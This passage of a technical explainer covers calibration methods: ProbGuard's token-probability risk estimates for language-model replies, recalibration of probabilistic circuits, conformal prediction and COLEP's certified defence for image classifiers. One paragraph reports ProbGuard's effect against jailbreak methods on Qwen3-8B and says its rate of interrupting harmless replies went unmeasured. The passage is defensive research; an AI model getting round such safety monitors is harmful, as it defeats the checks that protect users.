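3. A judge model called CalibEval labels each finished reply as safe or unsafe, and the unsafe fraction becomes the training target.

ProbGuard, a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3-8B, learns to predict this target from the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step so far. Once trained, it can estimate a risk without generating any continuations.

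Sixteen continuations give a noisy target. If the true risk is 0.01, about 85% of the targets will be zero. But the noise averages out over many similar examples, so training can still move predictions towards the true risk if the judge's labels are right.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard with three language models on 1,000 prompts from each of three safety datasets. After ten tokens, its calibration error ranged from 0.007 to 0.099. With Qwen3-8B on the PKU dataset, the error was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best of 13 other methods. Many of those methods were built to classify text rather than predict how it will continue, which probably explains part of the difference.

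The work on circuit surrogates lacks this comparison of forecasts with what the language model went on to write. However, CalibEval provided both the training targets and the outcomes. On PKU responses with existing safety labels, it flagged 94.4% of the unsafe ones and 5.8% of the safe ones. At those error rates, if 1% of replies were unsafe, CalibEval would flag about 6.7%. A model that predicted 0.067 would seem perfectly calibrated while overstating the risk almost sevenfold.

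The training prompts were also all harmful, so the estimates may not be calibrated for ordinary traffic. On AdvBench prompts, ProbGuard reduced the average success rate of six jailbreak methods against Qwen3-8B from 54% to 0.8%. These tests included only harmful requests, so they didn't measure how often ProbGuard would interrupt a harmless reply.

### The probability integral transform

We can also use held-out data to correct a model's probabilities after training, which is called recalibration. For the two-warnings circuit, we could record how often machines fail for each combination of lights and, when both are lit, replace the forecast of 0.428 with the observed 0.628. That corrects the answer to one query, but the circuit would still give a probability of 0.0428 to both lights being lit and the machine failing, while the corrected forecast implies 0.0628. To keep the answers coherent,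 we have to change the circuit itself.

In *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg propose a way to do this for continuous variables. They start with the probability integral transform, a standard check of calibration. Let F(x | y) be the predicted probability that a quantity is at most x, given evidence y. For each held-out case, we insert the value that actually occurred:

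z = F(x observed | y)

If the predictions are right, z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because

P(F(X | y) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u | y)) = u

Suppose a circuit predicts a temperature with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1 degree, but the real temperatures have a standard deviation of 2. About 41% of the z values will then be below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of 10%. A histogram with too many values at both ends indicates overconfidence, and one with too many in the middle, underconfidence. A circuit can compute each z exactly from two marginal queries.

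*Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes the usual correction, quantile recalibration. Let T(u) be the fraction of z values that are at most u. Replacing F with T(F) makes the new z values exactly uniform if T is known, and approximately uniform if T is estimated from a finite sample.

Uniform z values show only that the predictions are calibrated on average. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, found that ordinary recalibration can leave forecasts of extreme outcomes miscalibrated. In their test on day-ahead electricity prices, forecasts of negative prices remained unreliable after ordinary recalibration. Their method recalibrates each range of outcomes separately, then rescales the forecasts so that the average probability given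 to each range matches how often outcomes fall in it. This greatly improved the forecasts of negative prices with little loss of accuracy, but it needs enough held-out cases in every range.

### Probabilistic Calibrated Circuits

Joint training doesn't ensure calibrated conditionals, so Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg warp one of the circuit's inputs after training. They call the result a Probabilistic Calibrated Circuit:

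p_cal(x, y) = p(g(x), y) × |g′(x)|

The function g is chosen to make the z values as uniform as possible on held-out data. In the temperature example, if the bell curve is centred at 0, setting g(x) = x / 2 doubles the predicted standard deviation, which corrects the error.

The post says that the warped density is still a valid circuit if g has certain properties, but it omits the proof. A short argument works when g is smooth and increasing, covers the variable's whole range, and applies to a variable x with its own input nodes. If we multiply out a smooth and decomposable circuit, every term contains exactly one input distribution for x. We can therefore replace each such distribution q(x) with q(g(x)) × g′(x), which still has a total area of 1, and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. Marginal and conditional queries remain tractable.

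This argument shows that the circuit is still a circuit after warping, but it doesn't show that its conditionals become calibrated. Warping uses the same function g for every value of y. Suppose the circuit predicts a standard deviation of 1 for two types of machine with the same average reading, but the true standard deviations are 0.5 for one type and 1.5 for the other. Warping changes both predictions in the same way, so it can make the z values uniform overall while leaving the circuit underconfident about the first type and overconfident about the second.

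The warp also changes the probability of y given x. The new value is the old probability of y given g(x), which may be better or worse than before. The warp requires a continuous variable, so it can't correct a yes-or-no forecast such as machine failure.

*Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* reports no experiments with these circuits, and the fuller paper it announces doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The closest tested method is Dheur and Ben Taieb's own method for normalizing flows, which turn simple random noise into data. They rescale the noise so that its typical size matches held-out cases. This improved calibration, by their measure, and the fit to data across 29 tabular datasets and one image dataset. Like other flows, though, the rescaled flow lacks tractable marginals.

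### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction leaves the model's probabilities alone and uses them to build a set of possible answers. It needs a score for how badly a candidate answer fits, such as 1 minus the model's probability for it. We compute the scores of the correct answers in n held-out cases, known as the calibration set. To include the true answer at least 90% of the time, we put the scores in increasing order and take the one in position

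k = ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9⌉

as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The score of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at or below the threshold if its rank is k or lower. The probability of this is k / (n + 1), which is at least 0.9, and ties can only increase it. With 99 calibration cases, k is 90 and the probability is exactly 90 / 100 if there are no ties.

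The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so it holds even for a useless model. But an inaccurate model needs larger sets to meet it, so *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) compares methods with equal coverage by the size of their sets.

The two-warnings circuit shows what the guarantee does and doesn't provide. With a large calibration set from the real factory, the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.572, the score of a failure when both lights are lit. The prediction sets are then:

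| Lights lit | Prediction set | Machines per 10,000 | Sets that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Fails, works | 1,000 | 100% |
| A only | Works | 1,200 | 90.7% |
| B only | Works | 1,800 | 97.1% |
| Neither | Works | 6,000 | 89.9% |

Overall coverage is 92.3%, which meets the guarantee even though the circuit's failure probabilities are wrong. But the sets don't correct those probabilities. When both lights are on, the set contains both outcomes, so it can't be used to tell whether the risk is 0.428 or 0.628.

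Coverage is also an average over all machines. Of the 1,400 machines that fail, only the 628 with both lights lit have a set that includes failure, so coverage among failing machines is 45%. One remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, uses a separate threshold for each group. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses this method to get separate guarantees for feasible and infeasible points. In the factory, covering 90% of failing machines would mean including failure in every machine's set, because 608 of the failures are in the group to which the circuit gives its lowest failure probability.

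The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024) points out that any one calibration set can give coverage above or below the target. If no scores are tied, coverage typically varies by about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000. Under a stricter version, called a PAC guarantee, the particular calibration set used gives at least the target coverage with high probability, but the prediction sets are larger.

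The guarantee fails if new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases, because the two are then no longer exchangeable. An attacker who alters images to fool a classifier changes the distribution in this way.

### COLEP

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) combines conformal prediction with circuits to protect image classifiers from such attacks. A main network estimates the probability of each label, and other networks detect concepts such as an octagonal shape. Circuits then adjust the label probabilities using logical rules and the same weighting formula as the guardrail R²-Guard.

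In their example, an attacker alters a picture of a speed limit sign so that the main network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9. The attack doesn't fool the shape network, which gives "octagon" a probability of 0. The rule "a stop sign is an octagon" has weight w, and only two combinations are possible here:

- A stop sign that isn't an octagon breaks the rule and has weight 0.9.
- A sign that is neither satisfies the rule, which multiplies its weight of 0.1 by eʷ.

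The adjusted probability of a stop sign is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × eʷ)

With w = 1.5, the value that Kang and colleagues used in their experiments, the probability of "stop sign" is 0.67. The rule helps, but "stop sign" is still the more likely answer. The weight would have to exceed 2.2 to bring the probability below 0.5. Rules in the other direction, such as "a sign with the word STOP is a stop sign", can raise a label's probability after an attack has lowered it.

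### How the certificate works

To limit what an attacker can do, Kang and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of an image. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attack changes the image by a distance of at most δ, a smoothed probability g must stay between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − δ/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The researchers set δ/σ to 0.5, so a smoothed probability of 0.9 can't leave the range from 0.78 to 0.96.

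The circuit turns these ranges into a range for the adjusted probability. Raising the probability of "octagon" can only raise the adjusted probability of "stop sign", so its lowest and highest values occur at the ends of the ranges. If the octagon probability is between 0 and 0.1, the adjusted probability of a stop sign is between 0.45 and 0.89.

COLEP then computes the threshold from each calibration image's worst-case score, the highest score its true answer could have after any allowed attack. An attacked image's score can't exceed the worst-case score of the original image. The original is exchangeable with the calibration images, so its worst-case score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the allowed miss rate. A second theorem gives a lower bound on coverage under attack for systems that keep the ordinary threshold.

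COLEP's proof seems to have a gap when there are many possible labels. COLEP runs a separate yes-or-no test for each label, and each test can be wrong on at most a fraction α of all images. Kang and colleagues bound the final miss rate by the largest of these error rates, but the proof only supports a bound by their sum. With ten equally common labels and α = 0.1, the "stop sign" test could be wrong on every stop sign and still stay within its 10% limit. If every test failed this way, the final sets would never contain the right label. Setting each label's threshold using only calibration images with that label would close the gap.

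### Results on three image datasets

This problem didn't show up in the experiments, where coverage stayed above the 90% target. The table gives the results under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, with a maximum change of δ = 0.25. RSCP is an earlier method that uses randomized smoothing without rules.

| Dataset | Possible labels | RSCP coverage | COLEP coverage | RSCP set size | COLEP set size |
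|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (road signs) | 12 | 96.8% | 97.0% | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 91.0% | 92.3% | 3.56 | 2.55 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 50 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 5.98 | 4.57 |

COLEP gave smaller sets and slightly higher coverage on all three datasets. Under another attack of the same size, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell below 90%, as expected. COLEP's certified lower bounds on coverage were also higher than RSCP's at every attack size tested, by a large margin at δ = 0.5. However, these bounds rely on the disputed step in the proof.

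The certificate covers only small attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.25 lets an attacker change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by only about one brightness level out of 255. A sticker on a road sign would change the image far more, so the certificate wouldn't apply.

The coverage guarantee comes from the calibration data and exchangeability, and randomized smoothing extends it to attacked images. The circuit contributes the adjusted probabilities and their ranges, which mainly affect the size of the sets. If the rules were wrong, calibration would compensate with a higher threshold. For instance, one example rule in the paper is that speed limit signs are square, but the German signs in GTSRB are round. Such a rule would make the sets larger without reducing their coverage on ordinary images. The adjusted probabilities have no guarantee, so signs given a 0.67 probability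 of being stop signs need not be stop signs 67% of the time.

Exact inference also depends on keeping the circuit small. Kang and colleagues describe a circuit with one product for every way of assigning true or false to the labels and concepts. For AwA2, the 50 labels alone would require more than 10¹⁵ products. The circuits added less than half a millisecond to the classifier's running time, so the code presumably uses a more compact form. People also had to write the rules, 28 for the road signs and 187 for the animals.

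### Work since COLEP

Few if any papers since COLEP seem to have combined circuits with conformal prediction. *PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) adjusts a circuit after training to make it robust to changes in the data, not to calibrate it. The p-values in Wittelsbach and colleagues' membership circuits are closer to conformal prediction, but the false-alarm rate on real data depends on how well the circuit fits.

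Held-out data could fix this. Suppose a circuit scores how unusual each of 199 held-out familiar inputs is, and only three score at least as high as a new input. The new input's conformal p-value is (3 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 0.02. If the new input is exchangeable with the other 199, the chance of a p-value this low is at most 2%, however badly the circuit fits. The same method works for the batch test that rejected 82.3% of batches of 1,000 familiar digits, with held-out batches in place of single inputs. It would lower the false-alarm rate to the chosen level, but a p-value as low as 0.05 would require at least 19 held-out batches, or 19,000 digits.
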